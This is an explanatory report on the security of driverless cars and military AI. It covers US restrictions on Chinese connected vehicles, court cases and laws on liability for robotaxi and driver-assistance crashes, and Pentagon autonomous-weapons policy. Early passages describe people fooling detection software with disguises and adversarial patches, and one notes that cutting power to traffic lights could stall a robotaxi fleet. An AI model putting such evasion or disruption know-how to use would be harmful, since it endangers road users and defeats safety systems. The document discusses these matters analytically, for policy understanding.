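Armed forces publish much less about attempts to fool their software. The best-known public example comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers on a DARPA project spent several days training a system to detect approaching people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the sensor undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system was an experimental prototype with little training data, but the Marines needed no technical knowledge to beat it.

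Academic researchers have tried subtler methods. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) hid aircraft in aerial images from a detection program by covering parts of the aircraft with patterned patches. They used publicly available software, so their results have the same limitation as the early experiments on traffic signs.

Military software can fail badly even without an opponent. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental program for recognizing missiles that worked well on images from one angle. When the angle changed, it was right only about 25% of the time, though it estimated its accuracy at 90%.

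DARPA has funded research on defences against deception, and in 2025 it began a programme to assemble a team that attacks military AI to find its weaknesses. No armed force appears to have published a success rate for attacks on a targeting system in service. This secrecy is understandable, since revealing methods that work would help an enemy. But outsiders can't tell whether military systems are more resistant to attack than the laboratory programs, as most of the production cars were, or whether some have a weakness like the fourth car's.

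### Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

Two recent stoppages show that many driverless cars can fail at the same time. Neither was an attack.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Many stopped at intersections, and workers had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

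According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On the day of the outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for help at once that the answers came late. The cars may all have worked as designed, since the delay came from a shortage of staff to answer them. An attacker could therefore stop part of a fleet without hacking any cars, for example by cutting the power to the traffic lights.

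More than 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Reports began at 8:57 pm (Spooky, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*, 2026). Police blamed a "system malfunction" but gave no details (Los Angeles Times, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, 2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Nobody reported any injuries.

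More than 100 of the hundreds of robotaxis Baidu had in the city broke down on the same evening, almost certainly because of a shared fault. The fault affected a large part of the fleet but perhaps not all of it.

A crash record would show almost nothing unusual on either day. The stoppages are good evidence that a single problem can immobilize many cars, but weaker evidence that someone could make a whole fleet crash, because engineers usually program driverless cars to stop when something goes wrong. Making them speed up or steer into people would require much more control.

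### The US case against Chinese cars

Many carmakers send software updates over the internet, so they may already have the access to a car's software that an outsider would have to find. US officials worry about how a manufacturer that answers to a hostile government could use that access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) warns that cars with cameras, microphones and satellite positioning could send sensitive data to China or Russia, and that someone there could manipulate the cars remotely. Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services, so officials don't assume that a company could refuse.

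A 2025 Norwegian test provides some of the best public evidence on remote manipulation of vehicles. Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested an electric bus made by the Chinese company Yutong inside a mine, away from outside signals. It found that Yutong had remote access to the battery and power supply controls and could in theory stop the bus. Yutong could not drive the bus remotely, and the cameras were not connected to the internet. A Dutch-made bus in the same test could not receive updates over the air. The danger therefore comes with remote updates, which Western manufacturers also use. A manufacturer's nationality matters because it affects who might give the company orders.

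### The rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department's rule covers the software that lets a car drive itself and the car's external communications, such as its mobile, satellite, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections. It applies when the supplier has a "sufficient nexus" to China or Russia, which roughly means that the supplier is owned, controlled or legally governed from there.

| What the rule bans | Start |
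|---|---|
| Importing or selling cars with Chinese or Russian software for communications or automated driving | Model year 2027 |
| Sales of new connected cars by manufacturers tied to China or Russia, even if they build the cars in the United States | Model year 2027 |
| Importing Chinese or Russian communications hardware, or cars that contain it | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

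The hardware ban does not cover sensors used for automated driving, so a Chinese lidar unit with no external connection appears to remain legal. The rule also excludes vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. The department planned a separate rule for trucks and buses, which do more damage in a crash than cars.

Carmakers have to declare each year that they comply, which has proved difficult. Code passes through several layers of suppliers, some of which refuse to show it to their customers, according to Jacobs in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul*. Software could stay in use if its Chinese owner transferred it to a non-Chinese company before 17 March 2026. A transfer can end Chinese control of future updates, but it doesn't remove weaknesses already in the code.

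### Changes during 2026

On 18 June 2026 the department made the rule easier to comply with. Suppliers can now apply directly for approval of a Chinese-linked product, and carmakers may use any product on the resulting list without a permit of their own, as Mondaq's *Commerce Establishes Approved Supplier Registry Under Connected Vehicles Rule* explains. The department can demand safeguards before approving a product and can later remove its supplier from the list.

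Congress, by contrast, is considering the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which was introduced in April and would turn the restrictions into law and extend them to Iran and North Korea. The original version also covered more parts, including airbags and seat belts, according to Mondaq's *Congress Introduces Legislation To Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime*. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved the bill in July, although its chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that it needed substantial revision.

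In early December, House and Senate negotiators agreed on a version that would keep Chinese vehicles out until at least 2042. The Commerce Department could then extend the ban five years at a time on security grounds. The House was due to vote the following week under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to Stumpf in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*.

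A separate Senate defence bill would ban Chinese and other adversary-linked connected vehicles from US military sites in two stages, in July 2027 and January 2029. Mondaq's *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill* notes that Congress dropped a similar provision from the previous year's bill.

### China and Europe

China restricted foreign cars before the United States did. In 2021 news agencies reported that Chinese authorities had barred Teslas from some military sites and told staff at some state bodies not to park them at work, because of the cars' cameras. Rules from the same year require companies to store important vehicle data in China and to pass a security review before sending it abroad. Tesla opened a data centre in Shanghai. In 2024 a Chinese industry association certified that Tesla's Shanghai-built models met the data rules, and some local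 authorities relaxed their restrictions.

China therefore lets foreign companies sell connected cars but controls where the data go and where the cars may drive. A national standard will also require new cars with driver assistance to support continuous monitoring, data recording and remote management (Kong, 2026, *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*). Chinese regulators present this as a safety measure, but US officials worry about the kind of access that remote management provides.

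The European Union has no general ban on Chinese vehicles. New cars sold there must meet United Nations regulations on cybersecurity and software updates, wherever they are made. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that could restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including connected vehicles. Separately, the EU has imposed extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars to counter subsidies. Even so, its imports of Chinese-built vehicles passed 1.1 million between January and August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Major automakers urge US Congress to pass permanent ban on Chinese vehicles* (2026). If Chinese cars are a serious security risk, Europe is more exposed than the United States, which has hardly any.

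### Security or trade protection?

Research and accidents have shown that strangers can take over a car remotely, that a manufacturer can have enough access to disable a vehicle, and that a fleet can stop all at once. Cars also collect sensitive data that can leak. In 2024, German journalists and hackers reported that a Volkswagen subsidiary had left data on about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including precise locations for many of them.

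No public case shows the Chinese government disabling cars abroad or using them to spy. That part of the argument is inferred from technical access, Chinese law and the rivalry between China and the United States. The Commerce Department cautiously says that adversaries "could" extract data or manipulate vehicles. Senator Elissa Slotkin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in Gulf News' *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections* that "all of that data" goes back to Beijing, but the public evidence doesn't support so broad a claim.

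China's foreign ministry has called earlier US proposals "unreasonable suppression" and urged Washington to respect fair competition. Critics of the ban can point to evidence of economic motives. When Senator Bernie Moreno and Representative Debbie Dingell announced the December agreement, they spoke about jobs, manufacturing and subsidies (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). Large carmakers, which would face less competition, are lobbying for the bill. The United States already has tariffs of more than 100% on Chinese electric cars.

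Supporters can reply that a policy may protect an industry and still address a real danger. Tariffs raise the price of a car but don't change who controls its software, and they don't apply to cars that a Chinese company builds in the United States, which President Trump has said he would accept. Waiting for proof is also risky, because a government that planned to disable cars in a crisis would have good reason not to do it earlier. But that argument could justify banning almost any connected product, so it needs a limit based on how much harm the product could do.

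Whether the restrictions match the risk is a fairer test of the motives, and those in the 2025 rule match it fairly well. The rule affects American companies too, and Ford had to seek permission to keep importing a Lincoln it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). It also appears to distinguish between brands with the same Chinese owner. Geely owns both Polestar and Volvo, but only Polestar has to stop selling new cars in the United States from model year 2027. Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) attributes the difference to how each brand develops and manages its software.

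The bill follows the security risk less closely. A seat belt can't transmit location data to Beijing, though a faulty one could hurt someone. The bill also judges companies by their share of Chinese ownership. Senator Rand Paul objected that a 15% limit would hit Mercedes-Benz, where Chinese investors hold nearly 20% but have a passive role. According to *Un accord bipartisan permet à la Chambre de voter sur l’interdiction* (St-Pierre, 2026), the December version sets the limit at 20% and lowers it to 15% in 2030. Mercedes would apparently meet the limit at first but exceed it in 2030, even if its software and owners had not changed.

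Neither the rule nor the bill would have prevented the Jeep takeover, in which outsiders hacked an American brand's car. Security standards for every manufacturer, like those in Europe, are a better defence against outsiders. They offer much less protection against a manufacturer that misuses its own access, because its updates would arrive through the official channel.

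## Court cases and laws on responsibility for driverless cars

When a car hurts someone, courts have to decide who pays and whether to punish anyone. In an ordinary crash, they start with the drivers. A driverless car has no driver to sue or prosecute, and in a car with driver assistance, the person behind the wheel shares the driving with software.

### Who could be responsible

| Party | Possible grounds |
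|---|---|
| Driver or safety driver | Failing to watch the road or take over |
| Owner | Failing to maintain the car or, in some places, simply owning it |
| Manufacturer | Selling a car with a defective design or inadequate warnings |
| Software developer | Writing or testing the software carelessly, or supplying a defective product |
| Operator of the service | Sending cars out in unsuitable conditions, or training staff badly |
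| Remote assistant | Giving the car a wrong answer, for which the employer usually pays |

One company may fill several of these roles. Waymo, for example, develops the driving software and also runs the service.

An injured person in the United States or Britain can sue for negligence, which is harm through carelessness. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a study of how to model traffic rules and liability in software, the victim usually has to show an injury, a duty of care owed by the person who caused it, a breach of that duty, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. This test works well against a driver who was looking at a phone, but it is hard to apply when software was driving, because carelessness is a human failing.

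Product liability concerns the condition of the product rather than the conduct of a driver. Florida courts, for instance, use two tests for a defective design. A design is defective under the first test if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It is defective under the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Applying the second test to driving software can require experts, internal company documents and a lot of money.

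A criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil claim, and usually a blameworthy state of mind such as recklessness. Regulators can order recalls, suspend permits and impose fines, sometimes before anyone gets hurt, but they don't compensate victims.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its reconstruction in 2019:

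1. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement at each switch, so it failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
2. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false positives.
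3. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the test system was driving. At its earlier speed of 43 miles per hour, the car covered about 108 metres in those 5.6 seconds, and hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it within 30 metres. Even with 1.2 seconds left, immediate hard braking would have cut the impact speed to very roughly 16 miles per hour.

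Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers too little and not doing enough to keep them from becoming complacent. Some months earlier, the company had gone from two people in each test car to one.

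Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days for an undisclosed sum. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis to charge the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing a street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, a sensible response to a minor crash. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

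Cruise staff met regulators the next day. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings. Cruise's written report to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. A law firm hired by the company blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive anyone.

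| Authority | Action | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits, October 2023 | None |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Settlement over withheld information, 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Consent order over incomplete crash reports, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | Agreement to defer prosecution over a false report, November 2024 | $500,000 |

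The three penalties total about $2.1 million. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million in a private settlement, four to six times as much. Losing its permits probably cost Cruise more than either the penalties or the settlement. Its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials. The permit suspension was also based on the danger to the public. It is much easier to prove that a report is incomplete than that a driving decision was defective, because officials can compare the report with the video.

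### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, when he dropped his phone. He bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of Autopilot.

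Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), a filing in support of Tesla, they argued that the car should have had three more features:

- geofencing, which would have prevented Autopilot from working on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

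They also argued that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was.

A federal jury in Miami returned its verdict on 1 August 2025. It assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the judgment against the company to $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

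Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The Chamber argues that hardly any cars had the three features in 2019, that ordinary buyers didn't expect them, and that a system that brakes for objects outside the lane could react to false alarms and cause rear-end crashes. Florida law does judge a design by the knowledge available when the company made the product.

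The Chamber's argument that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash is weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a Cadillac whose driver-assistance system monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. That model is evidence that an alternative design was feasible, though one model doesn't establish an industry custom. The victims still have to show that the alternative would have helped, since McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

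Three state attorneys general want the court to cancel the verdict against Tesla or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would cut the punitive award by $71 million, to $129 million, if only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages counted. It would not reduce the award if the victims' full losses counted, because the limit would then be nearly $390 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

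The Chamber also predicts that large verdicts, which it calls an "innovation tax," will discourage companies from offering safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability rewards companies for making safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Neither effect is easy to measure from one verdict. The appeal was still undecided on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's latest request to throw out the judgment.

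### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish drew on accidents including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

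Of the three cases, Tempe fits Elish's idea best. Uber chose the one-second delay, the single-person crew and the disabled brakes, yet only Vasquez got a criminal sentence. But Elish's idea concerns people with limited control, and Vasquez had a good deal of control. Tempe police concluded that she could have avoided the crash if she had been watching. She has a partial excuse, because research on attention shows that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs help, and Uber knew it was relying on someone to do that. The criminal case seems unfair mainly because no one else was prosecuted.

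The Cruise car had nobody on board. The human driver in the other car, who fled, was the most obvious culprit, but the police had not publicly identified that person, and attention shifted to Cruise. In the Tesla case, the jury assigned most, but not all, of the fault to the driver and ordered only Tesla to pay punitive damages.

The pattern may have more to do with the type of law than with the technology. Prosecutors need an individual with a guilty state of mind, and the person in the driver's seat is the easiest to find. People who sue want a defendant who can pay, which usually means a company. In another California case that fits this explanation, prosecutors charged Kevin Aziz Riad with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, with Autopilot on, ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. He received probation, and they did not charge Tesla. But four well-known crashes are too few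 to establish a general rule. The opposite worry, that nobody can fairly be blamed, comes up mostly in debates about weapons.

### Britain moves responsibility to a company

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a car before it may drive itself on British roads, and makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat who could take over, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on, but has to take over if the car gives a proper warning. If the car needs no such person, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

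The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if a death or serious injury follows. Managers can be guilty too, so in a case like Cruise's, British prosecutors could consider charges against individual executives as well as the company.

The protection for users would not have covered Vasquez or McGee, because neither a test car that needs a safety driver nor Autopilot would qualify as self-driving. Both would still have been responsible for watching the road.

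An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, which leaves any dispute about the code to companies that can afford the litigation.

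Most of the 2024 Act has not yet been implemented. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the law firm CMS expects full implementation, including the authorisation scheme, in the second half of 2027. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). In July the government presented rules on marketing, the subject of the Florida plaintiffs' claim that Tesla misled drivers.

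From June to September 2026, the government also consulted on ten draft safety principles. The Act aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than the average-driver benchmark used in most crash studies, and harder to apply because data on careful drivers alone is lacking.

### Germany and the car's keeper

Under German law, a car's keeper is liable for injuries the car causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The keeper is the person or company that runs the car, usually its owner. Compulsory insurance covers the cost. The driver is also liable, unless he or she can show that the driver was not at fault.

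Germany kept this approach when it amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow highly and fully automated driving. A driver may look away from the road while the driving system is on, but has to stay ready to take over. In civil claims, a driver who used the system properly can escape liability, but the keeper can't. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a comparative study, describes the driver as still responsible for damage, which is too simple for these claims. The amendment also doubled the cap on the keeper's no-fault liability for deaths and injuries, from €5 million to €10 million per crash.

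A further law in 2021 allowed driverless cars in approved areas. Each car needs a "technical supervisor", who can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre from a distance. The keeper must also insure the supervisor's liability, so the supervisor is less likely to bear the blame for the system's failures, at least financially.

Victims can also pursue the manufacturer. A new European Union directive treats software as a product, which makes it easier to sue the developer. It also makes defects easier to prove when the technology is very complex. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

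### Traffic tickets in California

Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, under a state law passed in 2024, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

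The notice carries no automatic fine. It is useful mainly as a record, because the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit if violations accumulate. This suits a fleet better than a ticket for one driver would, because the same fault may affect every car, but it works only if the department acts on the notices. In 2017, Texas instead made the owner of the automated driving system the legal operator under traffic law.

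### Federal law in the United States

The United States had no federal statute on responsibility for driverless cars in late 2026. NHTSA can investigate and recall vehicles, while the states decide who may operate them and how injured people can sue. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars obstructing emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The agency is also developing a national performance standard.

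The main proposal for cars is the SELF DRIVE Act. It would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, allow cars without steering wheels, and override state laws that keep such cars off the market. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February 2026. One of its original sponsors, Representative Debbie Dingell, voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The bill-tracking site PolicyRisk interprets the bill as preserving victims' right to sue.

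Driverless trucks had broader support. In May a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill that would require manufacturers to show that their driverless trucks perform at least as safely as human-driven ones. The bill would also require remote drivers to hold proper licences and work from inside the United States, and it would count the hours they spend monitoring trucks towards the legal limit on driving time (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

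The full House never voted on the bill, despite the title of that article. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicts that Congress will extend the current highway law and leave a new one to the Congress that meets in January 2027.

A third proposal, the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, introduced in August, would prevent people from suing a manufacturer for failing to do more than federal safety standards require. Under current law, meeting those standards doesn't protect a company from such claims. No federal standard in 2019 required any of the three features missing from McGee's car, so the bill would probably have blocked the design claims against Tesla, though perhaps not the claim that the company misled him. Federal standards still contain little about automated driving, so the bill would protect manufacturers where regulators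 have set the fewest requirements. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems died in committee in March.

### A human driver's duty for a computer

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, propose that legislators give the software driving a car, which they call a "computer driver", the same duty of care to other people as a human driver. The manufacturer would be liable for negligence if the software drove in a way that would be negligent for a person.

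Their main reason is cost. Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and does $20,000 of damage, and experts would charge $100,000 to examine its software. A product liability claim would lose money even if it were certain to succeed, since each side in a US lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers and experts. Under the proposal, the victim would only have to show that the car ran the light.

Widen and Koopman's *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) deals with cars that ask a person to take over. It proposes giving the person at least ten seconds to respond before a court could blame them for not acting. Takeover experiments suggest that ten seconds would protect most drivers but not all.

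Courts already judge negligence mostly by comparing what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. They can judge a car's movements by the same comparison, without considering the software's state of mind. This addresses the objection that a computer can't be careless. *Mind the Gaps*, for example, describes negligence as a mental stance that only a human can have.

A more serious objection is that the rule ignores how safe the fleet is overall. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have 1,024. If a careful person would have avoided 60 of the 183, Waymo would have to pay for those 60 and get no credit for the 841 crashes that didn't happen. In 2017, the law professor Mark Geistfeld proposed a different test, under which a manufacturer would meet its duty on the design of the driving software if testing showed the fleet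 to be at least twice as safe as ordinary cars.

Widen and Koopman can answer that human drivers get no such credit either. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of lives still has to pay if she runs over a cyclist. A company with a safer fleet would also pay less under their rule because its cars would crash less often. If human drivers were at fault in half of their 1,024 crashes, they or their insurers would pay for 512, far more than Waymo's 60. Geistfeld's test would leave the victim of an obvious driving error without that claim because the other cars in the fleet had driven well. It would also require proof of a fleet's crash rate, which a company can't provide if its cars have driven few miles.

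The human standard may be too low in other situations. A car with lidar can detect a pedestrian in the dark whom a careful person would miss, and a court that compared the car only with a careful person might excuse the collision. A product liability claim would still be available, with all its costs. In the Cruise case, the human standard would have been enough to find fault in the second part of the accident, because a careful driver who has just hit someone finds out where she is before moving the car.

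## Military policy, treaty talks and responsibility for autonomous weapons

A court can compare a robotaxi with a careful driver because traffic law sets out how people must drive. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs whom and what armed forces may attack, but states haven't agreed on how much of each attack a person must decide. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other states and campaign groups want "meaningful human control".

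### The two standards

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A 2018 US government white paper explains that the right level of judgment can differ across weapons, types of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and nobody has to steer it or approve each target.

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group says such control requires predictable technology, a user who knows enough about the target and its surroundings, and a person who can intervene in time and be held accountable for the result. Supporters disagree about how much control is needed, and some want a person to approve every target.

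The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, would accept some weapons that choose their own targets. In 2021 it proposed a ban on those that target people and those whose effects their users can't predict well enough. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It also wanted armies to use them only where there are no civilians and a person can switch them off.

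The Department of Defense directive on autonomy classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The group must be a particular set of targets, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a type, such as a model of tank. A drone released over an area to find and strike armoured vehicles is therefore an autonomous weapon, because its operator has chosen only an area and a type of vehicle.

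The table compares how the two standards would probably treat four versions of the drone.

| What the drone does | US directive | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Homes in on a tank column that the operator selected | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Searches a small area without civilians for 15 minutes, while an operator can call it off | Possible with senior approval | Allowed within limits |
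| Searches a whole district for four hours with no radio link | Possible with senior approval | Not allowed |
| Also attacks soldiers on foot | Possible with senior approval | Banned |

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request instructions. The directive sets no maximum period or area.

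Time and area matter because the situation can change after launch. Suppose an average of one civilian bulldozer or armoured ambulance that the software could mistake for a tank enters the search area every four hours. If arrivals are random, the chance that at least one appears is about 6% in a 15-minute search (1 − e^(−0.25/4)) and 63% in a four-hour search. A careful check of the area before launch would therefore give the commander good information for the short search but poor information for the long one.

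The central issue is whether a decision made before launch can replace one made just before the attack. Supporters of the US standard argue that it can if commanders understand the weapon and where it will be used, and that a fixed rule about human control would exclude weapons that might spare civilians. Critics reply that an army can call almost any level of judgment appropriate, which makes the standard hard to violate.

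The word "meaningful" is also vague. Requiring a person to approve every target would not guarantee much, as the Patriot's shootdown of a British Tornado and the experiments on supervisors showed. The ICRC's limits on area, time and targets avoid part of this problem because they reduce the number of situations the weapon can encounter, even if a supervisor is not paying attention.

### Directive 3000.09

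The US standard comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, numbered 3000.09. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy and also co-wrote the aircraft-recognition experiments, said when the revised version came out in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The main safeguard is a review by three senior officials at two stages:

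1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design. They have to verify that it allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
2. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. The three officials check that tests were realistic, that operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it misbehaves. Lawyers must have finished a full review.

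Four groups of weapons don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming

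The second exemption probably covers the main uses of the Patriot and Aegis, the systems with the best-documented mistakes. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons at all. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that other policies already governed cyber systems.

Exempt weapons must still undergo the directive's testing, which includes realistic trials against an adaptive enemy and a search for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, the service that owns the weapon must keep collecting data and check that software changes haven't weakened critical safety features. A new senior review is required only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. Someone therefore has to judge whether retraining a vision system is a substantial change, and this is as hard for a weapon as for a car.

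The directive sets no maximum error rate. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. Lowering a limit on the error rate from 1% to 0.1% makes a failure-free test about ten times as long, so the size of the test programme depends on a number that the directive leaves to officials.

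In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver, and to report annually through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 congressional report that identified no weapon that had gone through it. When the group asked again in 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The lack of known cases could mean that the armed services avoided building weapons that required review, used the exemptions, or kept the reviews secret.

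Opinions on the 2023 revision differed. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review, but no major new limits. Experts told the outlet that the changes turned a vague process into one that a weapons programme could complete. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic took a less favourable view of much the same facts, concluding that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop.

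Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous also depends on how the military intends to use it. A drone whose software could search for tanks unaided counts as semi-autonomous if the army intends it to attack only selected targets. Commanders need approval to use it in any other way, but this safeguard is an order and is not built into the drone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of agreement about what an autonomous weapon is as a critical gap and calls for updated definitions.

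### Changes in US policy during 2026

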